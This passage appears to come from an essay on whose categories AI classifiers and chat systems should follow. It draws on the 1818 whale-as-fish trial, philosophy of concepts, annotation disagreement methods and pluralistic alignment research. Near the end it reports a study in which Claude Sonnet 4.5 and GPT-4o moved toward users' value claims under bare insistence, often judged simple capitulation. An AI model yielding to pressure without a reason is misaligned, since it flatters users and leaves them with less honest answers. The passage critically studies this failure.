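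Davidson also argues that it can be impossible to say whether a disagreement is about words or about facts. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word "yawl" for boats that you call ketches. To interpret him at all, you have to assume most of his beliefs are true. Davidson thinks nothing then forces you to attribute the remaining disagreement to your friend's concepts rather than his beliefs.

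Taken strictly, this would erase the distinction between a mistaken annotator and one with a different scheme. In practice, a few more questions usually make one explanation much simpler than the other. If your friend looks again and says he got the mast wrong, he made a mistake. Maurice's lawyers accepted every anatomical fact Mitchill offered and still called the whale a fish, so it would be strange to say they had a false belief about whales.

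Wang thinks that Davidson defeats only one idea of a scheme, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's, in which a scheme is a whole language together with the sentences its speakers accept. People can also have different schemes within a single language. New Yorkers generally used "fish" for any sea creature, while New Englanders, who hunted whales for a living, tended to separate whales from fish. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out differences like this, because they don't depend on a failure of translation. But it does mean that a developer can't dismiss another group's categories as impossible to compare with her own, so she should give a reason if she rejects them.

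### What nature, experts and purposes can settle

One reason to prefer a scheme is that it matches divisions in nature. Magnus (2014), in *John Stuart Mill on taxonomy and natural kinds*, explains why the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill valued such schemes. White things have little in common besides their color, but samples of phosphorus share countless properties, so a chemist who heats one sample can predict what will happen to the rest. Mill wanted scientists to use the groups about which they could make the most general statements. "Mammal" is an excellent group by this standard because someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can predict that it has lungs and suckles its young. An AI system that uses the category can make the same predictions about animals nobody has described to it.

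None of these predictions would have helped a tanner, because a whale's lungs have no bearing on whether someone has adulterated its oil. The philosopher William Whewell, who knew about the trial, wrote in a passage reproduced on the blog Evolving Thoughts that a name can be right for one use and wrong for another, and that a whale is a fish in commerce and law but not in natural history. Facts about nature can make one scheme better than another only after someone has decided what they want to predict.

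Even then, the facts may not show which features to use. Anderson points out that in 1818 there was no obvious reason to give milk and lungs more weight than fins, a streamlined body and a life spent in water. Darwin had not yet explained why some resemblances reveal common descent. Linnaeus, the Swedish founder of modern taxonomy, knew that whales had lungs and breasts when he first classified them, but he put them with the fish because of where and how they lived. He later moved them to the mammals.

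A developer who can't judge such matters herself might rely on experts, as ordinary speakers often do. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that his word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because he relied on other speakers who could. In 1979 another philosopher, Tyler Burge, imagined a patient who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, the patient accepts that he was mistaken, rather than replying that he uses the word differently, and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Following the experts in a case like this doesn't impose a foreign scheme on the patient, because he already meant to use the word as they do.

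The jury in New York was not persuaded by one of the country's leading naturalists, but naturalists were not the only experts. In a reply to Burnett, the historian Benjamin Cohen notes that whalemen knew the skin and outward form of a whale in a way that academics could not. Leather dealers were experts on oil. A developer can find out whether people defer to a particular group of experts by telling people what those experts think and asking whether they want to change their answers. Burge's patient would change his, but a Tongan speaker who learns that whales suckle their young has no reason to stop calling them *ika*.

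This test can mislead when people are wrong about what experts have found. Dupré suspects that most people who deny that whales are fish would say, if pressed, that scientists discovered that they aren't. Since "fish" is not a scientific category, these people are deferring to experts on a question the experts never answered.

Dupré would choose a classification according to its purpose. He thinks that everyday categories can be as real as scientific ones. Biologists have no use for a category of everything cooks call an onion, but there are objective facts about which plants are good for flavouring a stew. On this view, several classifications of the same plants can all be correct, and each has to serve its own purpose. A law against bad oil serves its purpose if it covers the kinds of oil that dealers tamper with. The witness who had known of fraud in whale oil therefore gave the jury a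 better reason to find for Maurice than anyone who testified about the meaning of "fish".

People can still disagree about what a classification is for, and then someone has to decide whose purpose counts. Lee wanted to protect tanners, Judd wanted to sell oil without an inspection, and Sharpe had never meant the law to apply to whale oil.

### Who gets a say

The people whom a classification affects have a strong claim to be heard, but sometimes they lack the words to make it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how Carmita Wood left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted name for what had happened, so she said she had left for personal reasons, and the state turned her down. Women who met to support her later chose the term "sexual harassment".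 Fricker calls Wood's situation an injustice, and not just bad luck, because women had had little part in shaping the vocabulary used to describe working life.

People can also lose terms that they already have. Anderson knew fishermen in Hong Kong who regarded whales and porpoises as anomalous, and therefore sacred, because they looked like fish but behaved like mammals. The fishermen would not hunt them, and if they killed one by accident, they had to offer it to their protective goddess. An AI system that classed porpoises only as mammals could not explain why the fishermen treated them this way. If it became the usual source of information about the sea, the fishermen's grandchildren might not learn the older category.

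A community's own terms are not always a reliable guide, partly because its members disagree, as Judd and the tanners did even though the oil law affected them both. The person who speaks for a group may not be the one who suffers when a category fits badly. Established terms can also cause the problem, as they did for Wood, whose colleagues had ordinary words such as "flirting" for what the professor did.

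The philosopher Sally Haslanger proposes asking what purpose a concept should serve. In a paper from 2000, she suggested defining a woman, roughly, as someone whom society subordinates because it takes her to have a female body. She intended the definition to help people recognise and oppose injustice, not to describe how they use the word. The history of rape law shows why people might revise a concept instead of describing it. Until the 1970s, US law generally did not count it as rape when a man forced his wife to have sex. An AI that learned the category accurately from the law of that time would have repeated the exemption.

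A concept designed for a just purpose can still fail to serve it. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom other people don't perceive as female. Another problem arises when a technology company designs the concept. A user who asks how many women work in engineering expects an answer about women as she understands the word. If the system uses a different definition without telling her, it will answer a question she didn't ask, and the company will have changed the meaning of a word for millions of people without their agreement. The company can avoid this by stating the revised definition and giving reasons for it, as Haslanger did.

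People who can't agree on nature, purposes or justice can still agree on a way to decide. The trial was one such procedure. Both sides called witnesses and questioned the other side's, a jury with no stake in the oil trade gave a verdict, and the legislature could change the rule afterwards. Someone who loses a fair hearing has a reason to accept the result even if he thinks it is wrong. Judd could at least see how the decision had been made and where to seek a different one.

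Whoever designs a procedure can influence its result. Sampson set ordinary people against scholars and New Yorkers against New Englanders before a jury of New Yorkers. A jury of Nantucket whalers might well have decided differently. A vote would not remove this influence, because no method of merging classifications is neutral in every respect. A verdict also does not settle every later dispute. Anderson reports that another court heard much the same argument in 1919, about whale meat.

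### From what most people say to what a system should say

Suppose a researcher had given New Yorkers in 1818 a list of animals and asked which were fish. Suppose also that their answers passed the test for a single scheme, and that the cultural consensus model classified the whale as a fish with near certainty. This would have been strong evidence of what New Yorkers meant by "fish", but it would not have shown that Judd owed $75. For that, the court also needed the premise that judges and juries should read a law by the common meaning of its words, which Anthon supplied in his opening statement. A good argument for this premise is that people can obey a law only if they can tell what it requires. That argument is about fairness in law, and data about how people classify animals could not replace it.

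A survey may show that most people classify a remark as an insult, but it can't show by itself that an AI system should do the same. Any argument from a survey to the design of a system needs a further premise about what the system should do, and that premise may be easy or hard to defend. If a system translates from Tongan, the premise is that a translation should convey what Tongan speakers mean, and hardly anyone would object. If a system advises pregnant women, the premise would have to be that medical advice should follow common belief. That could lead to deaths in Matlab, where most of the lay women blamed malevolent spirits for excessive bleeding after birth.

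The case for following the majority is strongest for everyday words, because only usage could make them correct or incorrect, as Dupré came to think about "fish". This is a plausible account of what a word means, but it doesn't settle which word a rule should use. When the New York legislature replaced "fish oil" with "fish liver oil", it changed what inspectors had to inspect without changing the meaning of "fish".

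In the consensus model, "competence" measures only how closely an annotator's answers fit the group's. Saying that a system follows the most competent annotators can therefore sound like a better reason to trust it than it is. If the group's answer is cruel or false, the most competent annotators are the ones who reproduce it best. The model also doesn't determine which group to ask, so the researcher has to decide that before calculating anything. Surveys in New York and Nantucket could each have found a clear consensus about whales, and the two could have been opposites.

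Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "aligned" similarly hides disagreements about values behind what looks like a technical question. They distinguish several things researchers mean by it, including that a system does what its developers intend and that it doesn't make society worse. A filter that perfectly reproduces the majority label of its annotators might do what its developers intend and still make society worse.

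The majority's categories still matter. Most listeners will understand a common category without an explanation, and a developer who departs from common usage substitutes her own judgement for everyone else's. These are good reasons to use the majority's scheme by default when a poor fit would do little damage, but they are much weaker when the damage falls on people outside the majority.

### Four questions

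Each philosophical position is convincing for some uses and not for others, so it is more useful to examine the particular use than to choose one position for all of them. The answers to four questions mostly determine whose categories should govern a use.

**Is there a fact to get wrong?** The fact has to matter for the use. Mitchill was right about the whale's anatomy, but the relevant fact was whether dealers sold bad whale oil. If there is such a fact, the developer should follow the people best placed to know it, even if they are few. The developer should ask this question first because the answer can rule out a scheme altogether.

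**Who is harmed by a poor fit?** Judd stood to lose $75 and a tanner stood to lose money on bad oil, while Mitchill and the jurors stood to lose nothing. Annotators, like the jurors, usually have nothing to lose. When the people who supply the categories aren't harmed by a poor fit, the developer should give extra weight to the terms and objections of those who are. She should also decide in advance which kind of error is worse. Courts have traditionally done this by interpreting an unclear penalty law in favour of the person who would have to pay.

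The choice of categories depends partly on whether everyone must use one answer. The court had to choose one meaning of "fish" because Judd either owed the penalty or didn't, but an encyclopedia can explain both. If a single answer is unavoidable, it becomes important that the procedure is fair and that people can challenge the result. Otherwise, the developer can build a system that keeps several classification schemes.

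**Can the user be asked?** A chatbot can ask in one sentence whether someone means fish in the zoologist's sense or the cook's. This doesn't work if nobody is present to answer, as when a program labels a million photographs overnight, or if the user gains from a particular answer. Judd, for example, had a motive to tell an inspector that his oil was not fish oil.

The answers differ a great deal between a system that records diseases, a guide to local fish and a platform's rule against hate speech:

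| | Disease label | Fish guide | Hate-speech rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact to get wrong? | Yes, about causes and treatment | Yes, about safety and legal limits, but not about the best grouping | Partly, about what words mean to those who use and hear them |
| Who bears the cost of a misfit? | The patient | The reader, and usually only slightly | Targets if the rule is too lax, speakers if it is too strict |
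| Must everyone use one answer? | In the medical record, yes | No | Usually yes, since the post stays up or comes down |
| Can the user be asked? | About symptoms and wording | Yes | Yes, but the author has a stake in the answer |

### A disease label

A medical system in Matlab would need both local and medical vocabularies. It would have to recognise the words women use for dangerous bleeding, including those that refer to spirits, or it would miss emergencies. It should then base treatment on the medical cause, such as a retained placenta, rather than on the local terms, even if the patient doesn't connect that cause with her bleeding.

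Experts have less authority over what should count as a disease. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Research played a part in the change, but people were also arguing about whether a trait should count as a disorder if it doesn't in itself cause distress or prevent someone from living well. The label harmed gay men and women, and activists among them led the campaign against it. A developer who adopts a medical classification should therefore separate its claims about causes from its decisions about which conditions to call disorders. She has good reason to accept the claims about causes, but the people who receive the label may have objections to the decisions, and she ought to hear them.

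For some medical categories, the system should ask the patient. Weller's informants in Guatemala did not agree about which diseases need hot or cold remedies, so a doctor could not predict a patient's beliefs from her group. But if she avoids "cold" medicines, the doctor needs to know before prescribing one.

### A fish guide

The fishing experts in Wisconsin grouped fish by family, value and habitat, and no one needs to declare one of these groupings correct. A fish guide can let readers choose whether to browse by family or by habitat. If it has to open with one arrangement, the more common one is a reasonable choice, because readers who dislike it can switch.

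The guide has less freedom when it gives advice about safety or the law. If mercury makes one species unsafe to eat, a reader's preferred grouping doesn't change that. If the state limits how many fish of a certain kind a person may keep, the guide has to use the state's categories, even for readers who classify fish differently. It should also be careful with categories that contain a judgement, such as "garbage fish". Listing suckers under that heading would present the majority-culture experts' opinion to every reader as fact, although the guide's search box could still recognise the phrase.

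### A hate-speech rule

A rule against hate speech is the hardest of the three. If a platform leaves a post up only for people who find it harmless, the rule loses much of its protective effect, since the post may still encourage some of them to attack its target. The platform also can't rely on the author's account of what he meant. Wrongly leaving a post up and wrongly deleting it hurt different people, so any definition will hurt someone.

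Writing down a principle does not settle whose categories should govern. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that instructions such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify how to weigh one against the other in borderline cases. Razeghi draws on Buyl and colleagues' study of alignment training data, which found that in a large share of examples the stated principles conflicted or none was decisive. Annotators had to decide for themselves, and the final label did not show how they had done so. Developers may therefore believe that their system follows published principles when it follows the personal judgments of a few hundred annotators.

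Suppose members of a minority use an old slur for one another as a sign of friendship. Annotators from outside the group may mark every such post as hateful. If most annotators are outsiders, a filter based on their labels will silence the people it was meant to protect. Asking members of the group would correct this, but they might disagree with one another, because some may hate the word no matter who uses it.

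The platform can make the problem more manageable by separating description from decision. To describe a post, it can ask annotators how they understand it, record separately what members of the targeted group say, and use consensus models to help summarise the answers. Whether to delete a post that half of the group finds friendly and half finds degrading is a decision, and it should be made by people whom users can identify and hold responsible. They should consult the groups that the rule affects, publish how it treats hard cases like this one, and hear appeals. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle prevailed over another, as a judge does in a written opinion. An author whose post was deleted could then dispute the reason, and the platform could change the rule if the author was right.

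## Training and designing AI systems that keep several schemes

A platform that wants to know how different groups read a post needs a model that can keep their readings apart. Take the old slur that members of a minority use as a friendly greeting. Ten annotators label a post that contains it, six of them outsiders and four of them members of the minority. Five outsiders and one member call it hateful, and the other four annotators don't. A developer can train a system on these answers in several ways, which give different outputs for this post:

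| Design | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Hateful |
| Competence-weighted label | Hateful, with odds of about 130 to 1 |
| Distribution over labels | 60% hateful, 40% not |
| Prediction for each annotator | Six people say hateful, four say not |
| Prediction for each group | Outsiders: hateful. Members: not hateful |
| Jury of six outsiders and six members | Hateful, by about 6.5 votes to 5.5 |
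| Jury of five outsiders and seven members | Not hateful, by about 6.1 votes to 5.9 |

The jury figures are averages, and they assume that other outsiders and members would vote in the same proportions as these ten people.

### Asking for opinions or for a rule

The meaning of the ten answers depends on what the developer asked. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own view, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply a given definition whatever they think. They tested the difference by giving 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the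 same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is low for the opinion group because one label was much more common than the other, so annotators would have matched about 67% of the time by chance.

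The short definition made almost no difference. Annotators who had it agreed no more than those who gave their opinions, and the posts they disagreed about did not differ systematically. A developer who writes a one-sentence definition may therefore think that her annotators applied a rule when they mostly gave their opinions. The detailed guidelines did increase agreement, but this shows only that the annotators could follow them. A consensus analysis of those labels would find a single answer key because the developer had written it.

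Prescriptive labels suit a platform that has to enforce a policy. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can correct the problem. But no guidelines cover every case, not even Facebook's, which ran to 300 pages in 2021. Descriptive labels suit a developer who wants to learn how groups differ, though she can't easily tell a real difference from a mistake, and she needs many annotators for each post. Röttger and colleagues mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 posts.

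A platform can use both by first collecting opinions to find out where groups disagree, then writing a rule for those cases, and then asking annotators to apply it. The designs in the first table matter most for the opinions, because disagreements among them may be worth keeping.

### What happens to the four dissenters

Majority labels need only a few answers per post and no information about the annotators, which helps explain why they are so common. If annotators split six to four in favor of "hateful", the developer keeps that label and trains a classifier to predict it. A standard training method gives the classifier a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it assigns to "hateful". The penalty is smallest when q is 1, so training pushes the classifier toward certainty even though the annotators disagreed. This does little harm if the dissenters pressed the wrong key, but a lot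 if the same people are outvoted on every post of this kind.

Weighting votes by competence can make the label even more one-sided. Suppose each annotator has a competence of 0.8 on their own group's answer key, and the two keys agree on 75% of questions. Because the members are outnumbered, the cultural consensus model would estimate their competence at 0.62 and the outsiders' at 0.75. The weighted vote would then give odds of about 130 to 1 that the post is hateful. Competence weighting works best when items have one right answer and each annotator has labelled enough of them for the model to estimate competence.

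A developer can instead train the classifier on the split itself. The penalty becomes

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 0.6, so the classifier learns that people disagree. Machine learning researchers call such a target a soft label. It requires several annotators per post, since three people can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A soft label also can't show who disagreed, or whether the 40% includes mistakes. And the 60% depends on whom the developer recruited. With four outsiders and six members voting in the same proportions, it would have been 48%.

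### Predicting each person

To predict how each annotator would label a post, a developer can train a network with a shared part, which turns the post into an embedding, and a separate output for each annotator. Training on a person's labels adjusts both the shared part and that person's output. This requires a record of who gave each label, and dozens of labels from each person. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative that uses embeddings for annotators as well as posts. It can handle thousands of people who have each labelled only a few posts.

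Neither version gives a personal prediction for someone who has never labelled anything. They also leave the developer with ten predictions when she may need one decision. If she averages them, she gets 60% again, and the four dissenters are still overruled, but after the model makes its predictions rather than at the start.

### Predicting each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each known group its own answer key. It resembles the consensus models with several keys, except that the developer specifies who belongs to which group. If everyone has a competence of 0.8 and guesses evenly between the two labels, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its label by 9. The outsiders' vote of five to one then gives odds of 6,561 to 1 that their label is "hateful", and the members' vote of three to one gives odds of 81 to 1 that theirs is "not hateful". *NUTMEG* still treats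 the one dissenter in each group as mistaken, so it can discard a minority view within a minority group.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the two groups disagreed about more items, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes a single answer key. But when the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG overestimated how often they did, so developers can't assume that every difference it finds is real.

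Recovering a small group's answers takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item recovered its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy. This is largely because the simulation assigned annotators at random. With five random annotators per item, about 59% of items get no one from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. A developer can avoid much of the extra labeling by assigning a few members of the group to each item.

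The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, dividing the annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than those trained on majority labels or on every annotator's raw labels. For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than the others. The researchers read the examples and found that some annotators marked encouraging remarks as offensive if they contained vulgar language, while others excused unkind remarks that seemed sarcastic. People of the same age or race may well differ about this, in which case separate labels for each demographic group don't help.

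### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. They trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had reported their gender, race, politics and other details. The model learns to predict each annotator's rating by combining embeddings for the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups.

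The developer then chooses the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men. When a new comment arrives, the program predicts how every annotator would rate it, draws many juries with that makeup, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median jury's result. For a yes-or-no question, each jury takes a majority vote instead. The median protects against bad predictions about a few jurors, but not against an error that affects most of them.

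Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied. The second figure is so high partly because the dataset would have given non-binary people at most about 3% of the seats. The chosen juries changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new classifications were better. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. An error of 0.62 is still large, because the researchers draw the line between toxic and non-toxic at a rating of 1.

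The program can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. For the post with the slur, replacing one outsider with one member is enough. This helps a developer see that the case is close, but it would also let her try different juries until she got the result she wanted. She should therefore fix the seats for each kind of post before she sees any results, and publish that allocation.

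Predicted jurors, unlike real ones, never hear one another's reasons. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes projects in which annotators discuss hard cases. In conflict zones, where disagreement about hate speech can reach 71%, discussion among local experts brought out context that a label can't express. Discussion is slow, so it makes more sense to use it only for posts on which predicted juries are nearly tied.

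### Where the minority's judgements went in HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested three of these designs on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 950 of the posts reserved for testing. On 405 of these (42.6%), all three saw some harm but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

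Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that people put the line between offence and hatred in different places. The 42.6% is only moderately strong evidence of this, because an even split across the three possible pairs of labels would give each pair up to a third of the disagreements. Posts labelled "offensive" were also the most disputed, but "offensive" is the middle category, so people can disagree with it by choosing either a milder or a harsher label.

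Better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to explain their labels. In 58% of cases where two annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Carelessness doesn't explain this well. However, the study had three annotators per post and no information about them, so it can't show whether the difference is cultural or personal.

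The researchers trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 posts.

| | Majority label | Soft label | Each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on the hate/offensive boundary | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
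| Average confidence when wrong on that boundary | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Predicting each annotator's label widened the accuracy gap between posts annotators agreed on and posts they disputed. It did worst on disputed posts labelled "offensive", where accuracy fell from 45% to 25%. But accuracy is a poor measure here because it compares each prediction with a single label, so a model that correctly predicted the dissenting annotator's label would be marked wrong.

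All three models sided with a dissenter about 30% of the time, which is a fairer measure. The researchers had averaged the outputs for the 106 annotators to get one prediction, and they acknowledge that this can hide minority views that individual outputs had learned. They couldn't try a chosen jury because HateXplain has no demographic information. The study is therefore good evidence against predicting each annotator's labels and then averaging them, but it provides little evidence about keeping the predictions separate. The one clear gain was that the model became less confident when it was wrong, which would help a platform decide which posts to send to a person.

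Muhumuza and colleagues want developers to change how they collect labels, for instance by replacing the choice between hateful and offensive with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. They predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary, but Xu and Jurgens cite research in which finer ratings increased the variation between annotators. A scale may be worth using anyway, because it shows how far apart two annotators are, but the platform would still have to decide where on the scale to start deleting posts.

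They also recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that hateful posts target. This would expose those people to abuse of their own group, so the researchers say participation should be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental-health support.

### People whom the models predict badly

Perspectivist models predict how particular people or groups would label an item. They are most useful for people who give unusual answers, but Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that the models predict those people's answers worst. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings and compared the predictions with the 5% of ratings they had hidden. They scored each annotator's disagreement as the average share of other annotators who had rated the same text differently.

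The squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale for each additional standard deviation in an annotator's disagreement score. On a scale from 0 to 4, that adds 0.4 to the average squared error. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. The amount of training data a person had supplied had no significant effect (estimate 0.001, 95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003).

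Some people with high disagreement scores have unusual but stable views, which a better model could learn. Others answer carelessly, and no model can predict random answers. The study doesn't separate the two groups, so it can't show how much of the extra error comes from a failure to learn unpopular opinions. A retest like Boster's would help tell them apart.

The finding about quantity is also limited because the researchers compared people who had given different amounts of data, but didn't remove data from anyone and measure the effect. People who label a lot may differ in other ways from people who label a little. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that collecting more labels from everybody will fix poor predictions for dissenters.

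Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that developers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. This is good advice for a developer who wants to enforce a rule, but if she wants to learn how people differ, such guidelines would improve the model's score by removing the differences she built it to predict.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A chat system can give fuller answers than "hateful" or "not hateful", so it can handle disagreement in other ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and views. The question of whether a whale is a fish shows how the three forms differ.

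An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. Such a system might reply that whales are mammals, that most English speakers today don't call them fish, and that the Tongan category *ika* includes them. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A developer could survey people, group similar answers, and drop those with too little support. A high threshold would exclude a small group's scheme, but a low one would give weak claims as much space as strong ones. Relying on popular support can also be dangerous, as the common beliefs about bleeding in Matlab show. A medical system would therefore need the extra safety restrictions that Sorensen and colleagues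 allow for.

A steerable system answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies. If told to use the Tongan category *ika*, it would include whales and leave out eels. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods for this that need little information about the user or group, including reward models that learn to score answers as a particular person would. Someone still has to decide which perspectives the system may adopt, and a broad one such as "Tongan" can hide differences among Tongans.

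A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 10% of New Yorkers counted whales as fish, the system would call whales fish in 10% of its answers. Researchers need this behavior to predict survey results. It would be absurd in a customs program, because one in ten whale-oil merchants, chosen at random, would have to pay the tax on fish oil.

Steering therefore best suits a fish guide whose readers can choose how it is arranged, and an Overton-pluralistic answer suits an encyclopedia. A hate-speech filter has to leave each post up or take it down, so none of the three approaches can make its decision, although a summary of the reasonable readings could help a moderator decide.

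Modular Pluralism, an Overton-pluralistic system, uses one model to merge answers from several others, each trained on a different community. The later *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present the range of views itself. A single model is simpler to run, but separate community models make it easier to trace where a view came from.

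Anyone who claims that a system is pluralistic also has to specify whose views count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows why with an invented example. Two groups of equal size choose between two options, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model reverses these figures, predicting 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its prediction for the whole population is still exactly right, at 50%, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

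Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a form of pluralism and the real people whose judgements it should reflect. Several of the 29 measured how well models can be steered towards, or already match, the views of particular countries and subgroups. The studies of Overton pluralism, in which a system presents a range of views, all used a general population, and none checked whether that range includes views that a particular country or subgroup would recognise as its own.

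### Settling the meaning in conversation

Often a chat system can avoid guessing by asking which sense the user means. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that two collaborators need to agree only as far as the task requires, so the system doesn't need a complete account of the user's concept. Someone who wants a list of fish for a dinner menu or an aquarium may never have to discuss whales. But if someone asks how many fish species live off New York, the system could ask, "Should I include whales?", which is easier to answer than "What do you mean by fish?"

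If an AI system designs a poster for a five-year-old and covers it in cartoons, the user can step in in any of three ways. She can add information about the situation, such as that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. She can suggest another way of thinking about the task, such as treating the poster like a children's museum rather than a birthday party. Or she can change the system's interpretation directly by saying that readability matters more than novelty. The last option is easier if the system has stated its interpretation, because she can then see that the interpretation covered colour and pictures but not the amount of text.

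The argument relies on cognitive theory and worked examples, so it doesn't show how much time such exchanges save or how many questions users will tolerate. Subramonyam and colleagues also don't assume that a system's stated interpretation is the one that produced its output, so a user has reason to check the next poster as well as the explanation.

Asking doesn't help if the system drops its answer as soon as the user objects. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) say that a system should mark the limits of any view it states (scoping), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones (signalling), and change its position only for a reason (repair). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 conversations and GPT-4o on 100; newer models have since replaced both. In each conversation, the user made a claim involving values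 and then insisted on it without new evidence or argument.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. Annotators judged that Claude was simply giving in to pressure in 49% of its changes of position and had a good reason for only 18%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 62% and 11%. Claude acknowledged the limits of its view in 25% of its first answers but only 12% of its second ones, so the disagreement became harder to see.

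The paper also multiplies the three behaviours together to get a score from 0 to 1, so an answer that doesn't mark its limits scores zero. Claude's average should then be no higher than 0.12, but the paper reports 0.21, so the separate counts are more trustworthy than the combined score.

The idea that an AI system should change its answer only for a reason is harder to apply to disputes about categories, because a user's repetition can itself be a reason. A user who says for the second time that she calls whales fish has confirmed which sense of the word she is using, and that is a good reason to use it with her, whereas repeating that the Earth is flat gives the system no new reason to agree. The system should adopt her category for the conversation without retracting its factual claims. It can include whales in her list of fish and still tell her that they breathe air, that biologists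 class them as mammals, and that other readers may expect a list without them.

### When categories change

All these designs learn from labels that people gave at a particular time. Munir and colleagues use the term "snapshot fallacy" for treating such labels as permanent facts. They cite evidence that annotators tagged race and weight in images more often during periods of social unrest, and that the tags stayed in the datasets indefinitely. They recommend that developers keep versions of labels and revisit them with the communities the labels describe.

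Prescriptive labels go out of date when someone changes the rule, and the developer knows when that happens, as New York's inspectors did when "fish oil" became "fish liver oil". Descriptive labels can go out of date without the developer noticing, because nobody announces that people have started to use a word differently. For example, members of a minority may begin to use a slur among friends years after annotators labelled it as hateful.

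Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer can change a jury as culture shifts without collecting a new dataset. But the program would still predict how each juror voted when the researchers collected the data, so choosing different jurors can't account for jurors who have since changed their minds.

To detect such changes, a developer can have people label the same set of items every year, using some returning annotators and some new ones. If the returning annotators change their answers, people are changing their minds. If only the newcomers differ, the population may be changing, or the developer may have recruited differently. Annotators often contradict themselves on a retest, so a few changed answers mean little. Because random slips go in both directions, many people changing the same items in the same direction is better evidence of a real change. If the labels are dated, the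 developer can train on recent answers and keep the old ones for interpreting older texts.

### Guessing a user's scheme

A model with separate predictions for each group can misjudge users if it applies their group's scheme to them automatically. In the example of the slur, a system that assumed every member of the minority found the post friendly would be wrong about one member in four. Xu and Jurgens warn that grouping people by demographics can also exaggerate the boundaries between groups, and that predictions for a group with little data may reflect stereotypes instead of its members' views. They also cite research in which demographic descriptions explained only a small part of the variation in people's answers.

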